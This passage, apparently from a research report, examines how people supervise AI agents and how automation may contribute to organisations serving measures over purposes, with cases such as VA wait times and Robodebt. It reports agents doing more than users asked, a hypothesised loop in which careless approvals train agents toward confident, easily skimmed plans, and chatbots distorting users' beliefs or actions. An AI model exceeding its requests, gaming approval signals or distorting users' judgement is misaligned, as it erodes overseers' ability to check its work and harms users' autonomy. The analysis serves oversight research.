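Research from outside the company points to similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information; some incidents involved both. People report accidents more readily than uneventful sessions, so these counts don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

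Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline more than growing trust. The practitioners also described agents that did more than they had asked while staying within their permissions. This is a limitation of permission prompts, which control what an agent may do on a computer. A person could answer every prompt correctly and still receive a program that ignores refunds.

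### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's systems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

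Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. On this view, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing, but it bases this on Anthropic's data, so it isn't independent support.

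The change in strategy is probably real, but the figures don't show that it leads to better supervision. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one. Once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. And people who have completed 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other new users from the start.

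Some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect preferences users already had rather than growing trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit those preferences. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have improved, staff may have been watching less closely, or both.

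Someone also has to be watching an agent to interrupt it. Anthropic found that in the longest 0.1 per cent of turns, Claude worked without a break for at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January. Few people are likely to follow every step for that long, especially if they delegated the task so they could do something else.

Whether interrupting is better than approving depends on the kind of mistake. If an agent is about to delete a database, a person can prevent it by refusing permission, while an interruption ten seconds later may be useless. If an agent is gradually building the wrong thing, each command may look harmless, so someone following the overall direction is more likely to notice the problem. Neither method helps much with a defect like the one in the billing program, which a person would normally find by examining or testing the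 code.

A fair comparison would therefore require counting the mistakes people catch and miss under each method. The autonomy data show how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have. Moray and Inagaki raised a similar objection to the early complacency experiments.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They assume that nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so people have to supervise it while it runs. The user must pursue her own goal, keep up with a rapid stream of plans and actions, and judge each request as an expert would. When this becomes too much, she falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Meanwhile, her skills fade from lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers will use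 her careless approvals to train later agents.

One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment with hidden defects gives the objection some support, since participants improved within a single session after learning that they had missed something, though few workplaces provide that kind of feedback.

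Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that a person needs attention and knowledge to use an explanation. A clearer display won't do much for someone who has been approving requests for hours or who doesn't understand the field. The disappointing experiments with explained medical advice suggest this caution is justified.

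Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that making human oversight unnecessary would take advances in agent design that nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. They add that training agents on users' ratings could make matters worse, because people tend to prefer confident and agreeable answers. These are good reasons to keep some oversight for now, but they don't show that people should do all of it. Mitchell and colleagues treat automated checks mainly as a supplement to human review, but Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

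Much of their evidence comes from people who were not supervising agents.

| Claim | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Did it involve agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop reading permission prompts closely | Anthropic's account of Claude Code and users' own reports | Yes |
| Developers use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests | A 2026 study of developers using software agents | Yes |
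| People who hand over a task lose track of the situation | Research on automation from 1995 | No |
| Long use of AI weakens skills | The Polish colonoscopy study, among others | No |
| People think less actively when they use AI | Brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | No |

Most of the evidence from agents concerns lapses of attention and shortcuts during the work. It supports fairly well the claim that people often supervise agents poorly. None of these studies directly tested the more distinctive claim that supervising agents for months makes someone a worse supervisor.

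Dissanayake and colleagues provide a weak test of whether long use of agents damages people's ability to oversee them. Participants with more experience of agents fixed about as many hidden defects as the others. But a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and heavy users may have been stronger programmers to begin with, which could hide a decline.

The same experiment gives some indirect support to the pessimists, because better programmers caught more defects. If delegating work to agents weakens programming skill, it should also make people worse at supervising those agents. The colonoscopy study raised that possibility for doctors, but nobody has yet followed programmers long enough to find out whether it happens to them.

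## How does a means become the end, and does automation contribute?

A programmer who misses a fault in an agent's refund code still wants customers' bills to be right. Goal displacement would require her or her employer to come to care more about something else, such as how many programs they delivered. Scholars have described several ways this can happen, none of which requires a machine. Automation may well make some of them easier, but the evidence is fragmentary and comes from different settings. It is weakest on whether automation itself changes what organisations pursue.

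### How rules and measures take over

Merton's 1940 account of officials also suggests why they come to follow rules for their own sake. A bureaucracy depends on people applying its rules reliably, so it encourages discipline, and officials may start to value the discipline itself. They become rigid, insist on formalities and adapt badly to unusual cases. A clerk who rejects a benefits form because the signature is in the wrong box may believe she is doing her job well.

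In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, joked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. In the 1970s central banks set targets for measures of money that had seemed to predict how the economy would behave. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have weakened those relationships anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

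Suppose that in the invented ferry company's early years, boats left late mainly because their engines failed. Punctual departures were then a good sign that islanders were reaching the mainland. They stopped being a good sign once the company could improve punctuality by shutting the gates on late passengers. Managers might care about passengers as much as ever and not realise that the punctuality figure had become misleading.

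In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about public projects, whose planners often could not tell what they had achieved. His law holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a number, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more likely they are to distort the work it measures. A teacher who spends the year drilling pupils for a test, even if she hates it, makes the scores less informative and has less time to teach everything else.

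Sociologists have studied a similar problem in organisations that do what they promise. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish two kinds of "decoupling". In the familiar kind, a firm publishes a safety policy and ignores it. In the other, the firm follows its policy faithfully, but the policy has little clear connection to safety. They consider this second kind more common and more consequential. Demands for accountability push organisations to carry out their policies even when the results are hard to observe. Bromley and Powell argue that monitoring such work makes organisations more complicated, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals.

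### When people adopt a measure as their own goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen opens *Value Capture* (2024) with a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen suspects that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but focused on steps because the number was clearer than anything else they cared about.

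He defines value capture by three conditions: a person or group has rich or half-formed values; their surroundings offer a simpler version, often a number; and that version comes to dominate their decisions, though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances. Value capture is broader than goal displacement, which requires an earlier purpose, because it can also happen to people who never had a settled goal.

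Nguyen's main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the US News and World Report ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking, schools had different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving local communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most schools reorganised themselves around the ranking formula. Nguyen thinks many administrators may have kept their values and merely responded to perverse incentives, because schools lost donations and applicants when they fell in rank. But most students seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

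People can also keep describing their values in the old way while using a measure to decide what those values mean in practice. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may say all her life that she cares about truth, yet judge each article by how often others cite it. She would be using citations sensibly, as a proxy, if she sometimes asked whether they were a good guide to what she cares about and changed course if they were not. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal.

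The political theorist Langdon Winner gave technology a larger role in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." Winner pointed out that hardly anyone in a large technical system follows the whole sequence we usually imagine, which is to start with a goal, pick a tool, use it and judge the result by the goal. Most people either work on one part of the system or consume what it produces.

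Winner described two ways such a system can reshape people's goals. The first is habit. People who have to be fast and efficient at work start to apply the same standards elsewhere, as in speed-reading courses, which treat a book as information to absorb quickly. The second is that institutions set up decisions so that only questions about how to do something have any influence. A wish to talk to distant friends, for instance, becomes a need to maintain and extend a telephone network. Merton made a similar point about technology, writing that know-how "takes on an ultimate value," as quoted on a Mars Hill Audio page about Winner's book.

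Winner accepted that people still want things and make decisions, but he thought the technology around them shapes what they want. He relied on examples and on other theorists, and he wrote that he could hardly see how, in the long run, it could be otherwise. His theory is hard to test because it fits any outcome, so it isn't much help in finding out whether a particular office has lost sight of its purpose.

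These ideas overlap, but they would look different at the ferry company, and in some of them nobody's aims have to change.

| Idea | What it might look like at the ferry company | Do people's aims change? |
|---|---|---|
| Merton's goal displacement | A gatekeeper shuts out a patient who is running down the quay and believes he has done well | Yes |
| Goodhart's law | Managers think more islanders are crossing because punctuality has improved | Not necessarily |
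| Campbell's law | Crews record late boats as punctual, or leave early to be safe | Not necessarily |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff faithfully file a report on every sailing, but nobody knows whether it helps passengers | Not necessarily |
| Value capture | A new manager assumes that a good ferry is a punctual one | Yes, unless they had no settled aim before |
| Reverse adaptation | The company makes timekeeping its mission because its dispatch system is good at it | Yes |

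### A claims office with a faster machine

A rising number is often what first makes people suspect displacement, but it is poor evidence on its own. Suppose an insurance officer works 480 minutes a day. By hand, she takes 10 minutes over each claim and gets 5 per cent wrong. With a new system that suggests decisions, she can approve each suggestion in 2 minutes, but 10 per cent of the decisions are wrong.

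| Claims in a day | By hand | Approving suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 48 | 240 |
| Right | 45.6 | 216 |
| Wrong | 2.4 | 24 |

The error rate has doubled, and the officer makes ten times as many wrong decisions. But the officer also makes 170.4 more right decisions and 21.6 more wrong ones, a ratio of 7.9, so the change is a loss only if a wrong decision does more than about eight times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does five times as much, the net benefit of a day's work rises from 33.6 units to 96. If it does ten times as much, the net benefit falls from 21.6 units to −24, which means the work does more harm than good.

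This assumes that at least 240 claims are waiting and that leaving a claim undecided does neither good nor harm. If only 48 claims arrive each day, the officer makes 43.2 right decisions with the machine instead of 45.6, and 4.8 wrong ones instead of 2.4. She gains only 384 minutes, and their value depends on how she uses them.

The number of closed claims rises fivefold whether we count a mistake as a loss of five units or ten, so the rise can't show whether the office has forgotten its purpose. If hundreds of families were waiting for money, the office may be serving that purpose much better than before.

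We learn more from how managers respond when they find out that the count no longer tracks the purpose. Suppose they discover that a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a right decision does good. If they slow the officers down, they were using the count as a proxy and still had control of it, in Nguyen's sense. If they accept the finding but keep the target at 240 and reward officers who beat it, the count has probably replaced the purpose as their goal. Even then, we would want to know whether they had changed their minds about what matters or feared losing their own bonuses.

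### Does automation push people towards the measure?

Automation may contribute to goal displacement because supervisors of automated work lose contact with its outcomes and judge it by indicators instead. They or their employers may then try to improve the indicators, and any improvement could strengthen everyone's reliance on them. Each step is plausible, but some are much better supported by evidence than others.

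#### Supervisors lose contact with outcomes

People who supervise automation tend to look less at the underlying information, as the air traffic controllers did when their aid missed a conflict. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which software developers using coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review."

Automation takes away the contact that comes from handling each case, but whether supervisors also lose other kinds of contact, such as learning the results of decisions, depends on their employers' choices. An officer who handles claims by hand reads every claimant's letter, yet she may never learn what happened to a family after she refused to pay. With the machine she reads fewer letters, but her employer could use the time she saves to have her telephone some of the claimants. The employer could also use the system's records to trace which decisions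 an appeal later overturned.

#### They judge the work by indicators

The volume of automated work makes indicators hard to avoid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a person can occupy. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors the system and deals with exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It argues that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many, while reviewing overall performance reveals harm to individuals late. This is sensible, but it is an assertion and not a finding. (It also describes Linda Skitka's experiment of 1999, whose participants were students, as a study of flight crews.)

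Some direct evidence comes from programming. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Still, people don't always let an indicator replace their own judgement. In the study with hidden defects, most participants kept checking the code after it passed the required tests, although their extra checks often missed the fault.

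#### The indicators become targets

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that when automated work runs smoothly, organisations have a reason to raise quotas, which leaves people less time to verify anything. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but the claims office example shows how it could happen.

Suppose the officer stops reading the suggestions properly and approves each one in a minute, and 20 per cent of her decisions are wrong. She closes 480 claims a day, of which 384 are right and 96 wrong. Compared with spending two minutes on each, she makes 168 more right decisions and 72 more wrong ones. The office is worse off if a wrong decision does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. But a manager who looks only at closed claims will think her performance has doubled, and may ask her colleagues to match it.

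This is the most direct way complacency could lead to goal displacement. It could happen even if the officer still cares about claimants. She only has to check less, as people often do with reliable machines, and a manager who rewards the result makes careful work harder for everyone. But the effect depends on what the manager counts. If he also examined 100 closed claims each week, he would expect to find about 20 errors instead of 10.

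Good evidence shows that people pursue indicators, but much of it doesn't involve automation. The law schools changed their admissions and teaching in response to a published list. Nguyen also describes the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on rising in the ranking, although no reward depended on it.

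Automation might make goal displacement worse by removing small acts of discretion. A human gatekeeper who sees a patient running down the quay can hold the boat for a minute and accept a slightly worse punctuality figure. A system that closes the gates on schedule will shut her out unless its designers have allowed for exceptions. This suggests that automation makes a difference, but we would need to compare automated and staffed gates to know how large it is.

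#### Good figures strengthen the indicators

Once enough people act on a measure, ignoring it can become harmful. Law schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking, lost donations and attracted fewer applicants, so schools that followed the ranking formula did better partly because everyone else was following it too.

A measure can also lead people to neglect whatever it leaves out. Winner described American secondary-school pupils who spent much of their final years practising for computer-scored entrance tests that did not require them to write. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that, if this continued, schools would not value writing and teachers would not demand it. Once a school stops teaching an unmeasured skill, fewer people there may notice its loss.

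But reinforcement is not inevitable. An insurer that makes 24 wrong decisions a day per officer will hear from angry customers, lawyers and perhaps a regulator, unless the mistakes affect people who cannot complain. Bromley and Powell also found constant reform, and organisations that keep changing their procedures may replace a measure before anyone becomes attached to it.

#### How strong is the whole argument?

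An argument with several steps is less certain than any one of its steps. If each of the four steps occurred in 80 per cent of the offices where the earlier ones had, all four would occur in only about 41 per cent of offices. The 80 per cent is an invented figure, and the true proportions could be much higher or lower. The existing studies also don't follow the same people through all four steps. The studies of attention come from simulators and programming tasks, and the studies of indicators come mainly from schools, universities and governments.

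Researchers could test this better by introducing automation in randomly chosen offices and keeping performance measures the same in all offices, with or without automation. After a year or two, they could give staff cases in which the measure and the purpose conflict and see which they followed. None of the studies described here did this. For now, automation can plausibly contribute to goal displacement where employers reward volume and rarely look at outcomes, but there is not enough evidence to say that it generally causes it.

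### Asking a machine what to value

AI systems may also affect people's aims more directly, because people can ask them what to think or do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product.

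They were interested in conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that do not reflect their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into thinking that economic needs should come first when she doesn't really believe it. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then submit it even though it misstates her view.

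The researchers could not see users' true values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| Kind of influence | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements not the user's own | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
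| Actions that do not reflect the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, a product with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

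Some users asked a chatbot whether they or their partners were in the wrong, accepted its verdict and made decisions about the relationship based on it. Others sent messages the chatbot had written and regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me."

The absence of confirmed changes in value judgements is weak reassurance, because the method could detect a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted gradually may never do that. The ratings were also approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so this still allows a good deal of disagreement between "moderate" and "severe".

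Goal displacement usually takes months or years, but Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time. They found that the potential for these harms rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of user-rated conversations. However, the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, and as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes make up less of the sample. The study is good evidence that some people hand over personal judgements to a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether their goals change, and it provides little evidence about workplaces.

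### When careless approval trains the machine

Those ratings bear on another worry, which is that people's lapses could shape the AI systems they use. Developers commonly train language models partly on human feedback, so that answers people approve of become more likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with agents:

1. A tired user approves an agent's plans quickly, perhaps because they read fluently.
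2. The developer treats these approvals as evidence that the plans were good.
3. Training on them favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim.
4. Users find such plans harder to scrutinise and approve them even more readily.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The developer wants work that people have examined and found correct, but it measures approval, which gradually becomes a less reliable sign of that. The ferry company's punctuality figure had the same problem, but here the measure also changes the machine that people are supposed to be checking.

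Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and report no case of it being observed from beginning to end, but there is evidence for parts of it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so approval can be a poor sign of scrutiny. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations.

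But the same study gives a reason not to assume that the rest of the loop follows. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them and that developers can use in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not make harmful ones much more or less common.

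That result comes from one preference model and a set of artificial chatbot conversations, so it doesn't rule out the loop for agents, whose users may approve hundreds of actions while tired. It does suggest that the signal developers train on can differ from users' immediate reactions. Developers also rely increasingly on feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues worry that this leaves people less able to correct a system, but it would also give careless human approvals less influence over training.

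Careful checking could also reinforce itself, much as careless checking might. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging an AI that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." One aim was to learn how the best judges work, so that developers could train models to imitate them and get better feedback for later models.

Detecting the loop in practice would require records that developers have but outsiders usually don't. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. A developer could test whether careless approvals are the cause by training one version of an agent on all its users' approvals and another only on those that followed a proper review, then comparing how often people catch each version's mistakes.

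### Displacement without machines

Goal displacement does not require automation. Merton described it in officials in 1940, and a magazine's ranking was enough to change what law students wanted. But automation could still make goal displacement more frequent or faster.

The objection complicates the study of any particular office, because organisations often introduce new targets along with new machines. If staff at a claims office lose interest in claimants after automation, the new target may be responsible, and it might have had the same effect on officers working by hand. Comparing the office before and after automation could not separate the effect of the target from that of the machine.

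Automation might even protect against the kind of displacement that Merton described. A gatekeeper who had enforced a closing time for twenty years might take pride in the rule and resist changing it, whereas the ferry company could change the time in its software in an afternoon. But the gatekeeper has to face the people he leaves behind, and if he complains to his managers, they have to defend the rule or change it. Once software enforces the rule, nobody on the staff may have a reason to raise the matter, and the rule can stay in force because no one thinks about it.

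### Goals that ought to change

A different objection is that people may be right to change their goals when a new tool changes what is possible. Winner's definition of reverse adaptation makes no exception for this. Someone who gets a telephone may start to think she should speak to her sister every week, an aim that would have been pointless when a letter took a month. She has adjusted her ends to the available means, and she is probably better off.

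Losing an old skill can be harmless too. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. They do not count this as disempowering, because the lost skill is not essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. (After the Royal Majesty, we might add that a navigator still needs some way to tell when the GPS is wrong.)

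Nguyen thinks revising one's values is part of living well. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of managing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. Because of that experience, he changed his goal to finding elegant climbs and moving on them with as much control as he could, and he came home feeling restored. He objects to value capture because people take a measure as they find it and do not make such adjustments.

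This gives us a rough way to tell healthy revision from displacement. Suppose the claims office can now settle in a day what used to take a month, and it decides to give speed more weight than before. Its managers may have found that families fall into debt while they wait, a reason that would still make sense if nobody counted closed claims. But if they can say only that the new system is fast and the figures look good, they have probably changed their goal to suit the system.

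But an office has less freedom to revise its goals than a climber does. Nguyen's change of goal mainly affected himself, while claimants are harmed if an insurer decides that accuracy matters less. Even if the change is sincere and well argued, managers may not have the right to make it, particularly if the policy they sold or the law commits them to something else.

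## Which technical systems came to serve a measure instead of their purpose?

The clearest case is appointment scheduling at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where staff kept reported waiting times short while thousands of veterans had no appointment. Other well-known cases are harder to classify. Evidence from the first year or so of a computerised rating system in the Vietnam War doesn't show goal displacement, and the people behind Australia's Robodebt scheme and Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have had the wrong goal from the start. Some companies recently began counting their employees' use of AI and soon found employees padding the figures, but these companies dropped or lowered their targets within months.

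### A test for goal displacement

To count as goal displacement, a case should meet three conditions:

1. The organisation had a different purpose on record, for example in a law or a public announcement, before the measure took over.
2. People served the measure in ways that harmed the purpose.
3. They carried on after warnings that this was happening.

The invented ferry company would meet this test if its managers learned that hospital patients were missing the boat but kept shutting the gates on them and rewarding punctuality. If the managers didn't know about the patients, they might simply have chosen a poor measure. If crews wasted time on forms nobody read but islanders still got across, the company would still be serving its purpose.

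Fraud differs from goal displacement because it can leave the organisation's goal intact. A crew member who records a late boat as punctual is deceiving a company that may still want to serve its passengers. His lie becomes evidence of displacement if managers encourage it or deliberately avoid finding out. A technical fault can also leave the goal intact. The Royal Majesty's officers wanted to reach Boston throughout, and a working antenna would have got them there. An organisation that only ever wanted the number may do great harm, but it has not displaced a goal because it never had another one.

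The test can't show whether managers who keep a bad target value it or only fear missing it. It also can't show how common displacement is, because these cases are known mainly through investigations and leaks, which tend to come after something has gone badly wrong.

### Rating hamlets in Vietnam

In January 1967, American officials in South Vietnam launched the Hamlet Evaluation System at the request of the US Secretary of Defense. Its purpose was to track "pacification", the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and win its people's support. Every month, the American adviser in each district rated the military, political, economic and social condition of every hamlet there. Provincial staff reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

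The Hamlet Evaluation System was already highly controversial at the time, according to Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*. It could have led to goal displacement, with advisers raising their ratings to please their superiors and commanders mistaking better ratings for a safer countryside. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) tested for the first of these in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, which the US Army commissioned. They visited 40 district teams and 18 provincial ones, sent Vietnamese students to interview people in the hamlets, and compared the advisers' ratings with those of other observers. They concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings, and found that ratings did not drift upwards over an adviser's tour of duty.

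One of their comparisons gives some reason for doubt. It covers 28 advisers and sets their ratings beside those of the study's own analysts.

| Hamlets the adviser had to rate | Agreed with the analysts | Rated higher | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 40–79 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 or more | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the eight advisers who disagreed with the analysts gave higher ratings, and all seven had at least 40 hamlets to rate. This looks more like overwork than dishonesty. An adviser with 80 hamlets can't visit them all in a month, and he may accept a local official's favorable account of those he misses. But the sample is too small to prove much.

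Advisers also had little to gain from inflating their ratings. The provincial officers who wrote the advisers' performance reports denied considering whether the ratings had gone up or down. They might have denied it even if it were true, but almost all the regional and provincial headquarters made little use of the ratings in managing their work. Regional staff used them mainly to prepare briefings. The ratings are therefore unlikely to have replaced the purpose of the work at these headquarters. The findings don't cover officials in Saigon and Washington, who may have relied on the ratings much more.

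Some officers objected that they could not learn what they needed to know about this kind of war from computer records. Advisers complained more specifically that the form gave credit for government schools but not for private ones. In some districts they thought private business was doing more than government programmes to improve people's lives. This is a serious weakness, because two observers can agree on a hamlet's rating by counting government programmes without learning whether its people support the government. Pool and colleagues tested only whether observers agreed, because they had no independent standard of how pacified a hamlet was.

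The evidence is therefore consistent with an ordinary, imperfect survey. Later researchers also found the ratings useful. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* reports that killings of civilians varied with each side's control of territory, as existing theories predicted. That pattern would be surprising if the ratings were mostly made up.

Only one of the three conditions, the recorded purpose, is clearly present in this early period, but the system ran for several more years. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders emphasized the ratings more, their subordinates might take this as a call to show progress rather than reality.

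### Waiting times at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics that are supposed to give veterans timely care. Its internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, investigated reports that veterans had died while waiting for appointments in Phoenix, Arizona. Its *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found that staff had used the scheduling system to make waits look much shorter than they were.

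The system often measured a wait from the veteran's "desired date" to the date of the appointment. Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March and asks for the earliest possible appointment, which is on 10 April. If the scheduler enters 1 March as the desired date, the system records a wait of 40 days. If she offers him 10 April and enters that as the desired date once he accepts, the system records a wait of zero.

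The VA wanted new patients to have an appointment within 14 days. A scheduler at one site told investigators that supervisors received a list of the schedulers whose appointments missed this goal, and that schedulers changed the dates to keep their names off it. In Phoenix, 30 of the 79 employees investigators interviewed said they had entered the wrong desired date. The inspector general's staff checked samples of appointments against the hospital's claims for 2013.

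| Claim | Hospital's figure | Inspector general's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted | 86% | 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days | 50% | 16% |

Even the lower estimates are flattering, because they include only veterans who eventually had an appointment.

The way staff handled real appointments is better evidence of displacement than the false dates, which could be fraud alone. The Phoenix director, Sharon Helman, had set a "Wildly Important Goal" that every primary care doctor's third-next available appointment should be no more than seven days away. Hospitals use the third opening because the first two may only reflect cancellations. The measure is reasonable, but a clinic can also improve its result by treating fewer people. One scheduler said that doctors and nurses had told staff to cancel patients' appointments to keep a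 slot open within seven days. Another doctor was leaving most of his 8 a.m. slots empty.

Schedulers also held back new patients' requests, which kept appointments open on the calendar. By August 2013 the third-next available appointment for new patients was on average about 12 days away, but about 1,200 veterans were on an electronic list waiting to be scheduled. In 2014 investigators found more than 3,500 others who were not on the official list.

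Some of the improvement was real. In late 2012 the figure fell from 231 days to about 129 when the hospital gave earlier appointments to new patients who had faced waits of more than 90 days. The later fall, from 111 days to about 18, came while schedulers were holding back requests.

Several employees objected. In June 2013 an administrative assistant noticed a chart showing that new patients waited an average of 36.8 days. He knew of one veteran who had waited more than 60, and he suggested checking the method before the director reported the figures outside the hospital. In July a program analyst wrote, "I think it's unfair to call any of this a success". The analyst pointed out that veterans had been better off under the old, longer waits, because once they had an appointment they could at least use other services and try for a cancelled slot. An ethics meeting that month recommended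 publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the good news, but the hospital did not do so at the time.

National officials had also been warned repeatedly. A 2010 memorandum had described many of the tricks, and the inspector general had issued 20 reports on waiting times and access to care since 2005. In May 2013 a senior official waived a rule requiring hospital directors to certify each year that they were following the scheduling policy. Directors had resisted certifying results that the inspector general might later find inaccurate.

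A shortage of doctors explains why veterans waited. The VA's own audit concluded that its clinics could not have met the 14-day target with the appointments they had. But the shortage doesn't explain why staff hid the waits, and the false figures made it harder to see that clinics needed more doctors.

Personal gain also played a part. Helman received a bonus of $8,495 and a pay rise after a review in which she claimed large improvements, though the VA later took both back. Doctors' pay depended partly on their third-next available appointment. But an audit found that 76 per cent of VA facilities had at least one case of staff being told to enter a false desired date, which fraud by a few individuals would hardly explain. The department had rewarded low reported waiting times for years while its watchdog was reporting that the figures were unreliable.

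This case meets all three conditions. Investigators examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays. Six of those 28 had died, but the investigators could not conclude that the delays had caused their deaths.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's government introduced a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income that people on benefits had to report every fortnight with annual figures from the tax office, and asked them to explain any apparent discrepancy. If they did not provide details, the government often spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

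This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she truthfully reported nothing. The government then asks her to repay money she never owed.

In 2021 an Australian judge, Bernard Murphy, said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that warnings had come early. In 2014 government lawyers had advised that this use of averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government did not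 appeal, but it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

Robodebt clearly meets the conditions of harm and persistence, but it is less clear that savings replaced an earlier purpose. The government was already counting on savings of more than A$1 billion when it announced the scheme, before it sent most of the letters. If ministers and officials wanted savings all along, the scheme did what they intended, and the problem was their aim.

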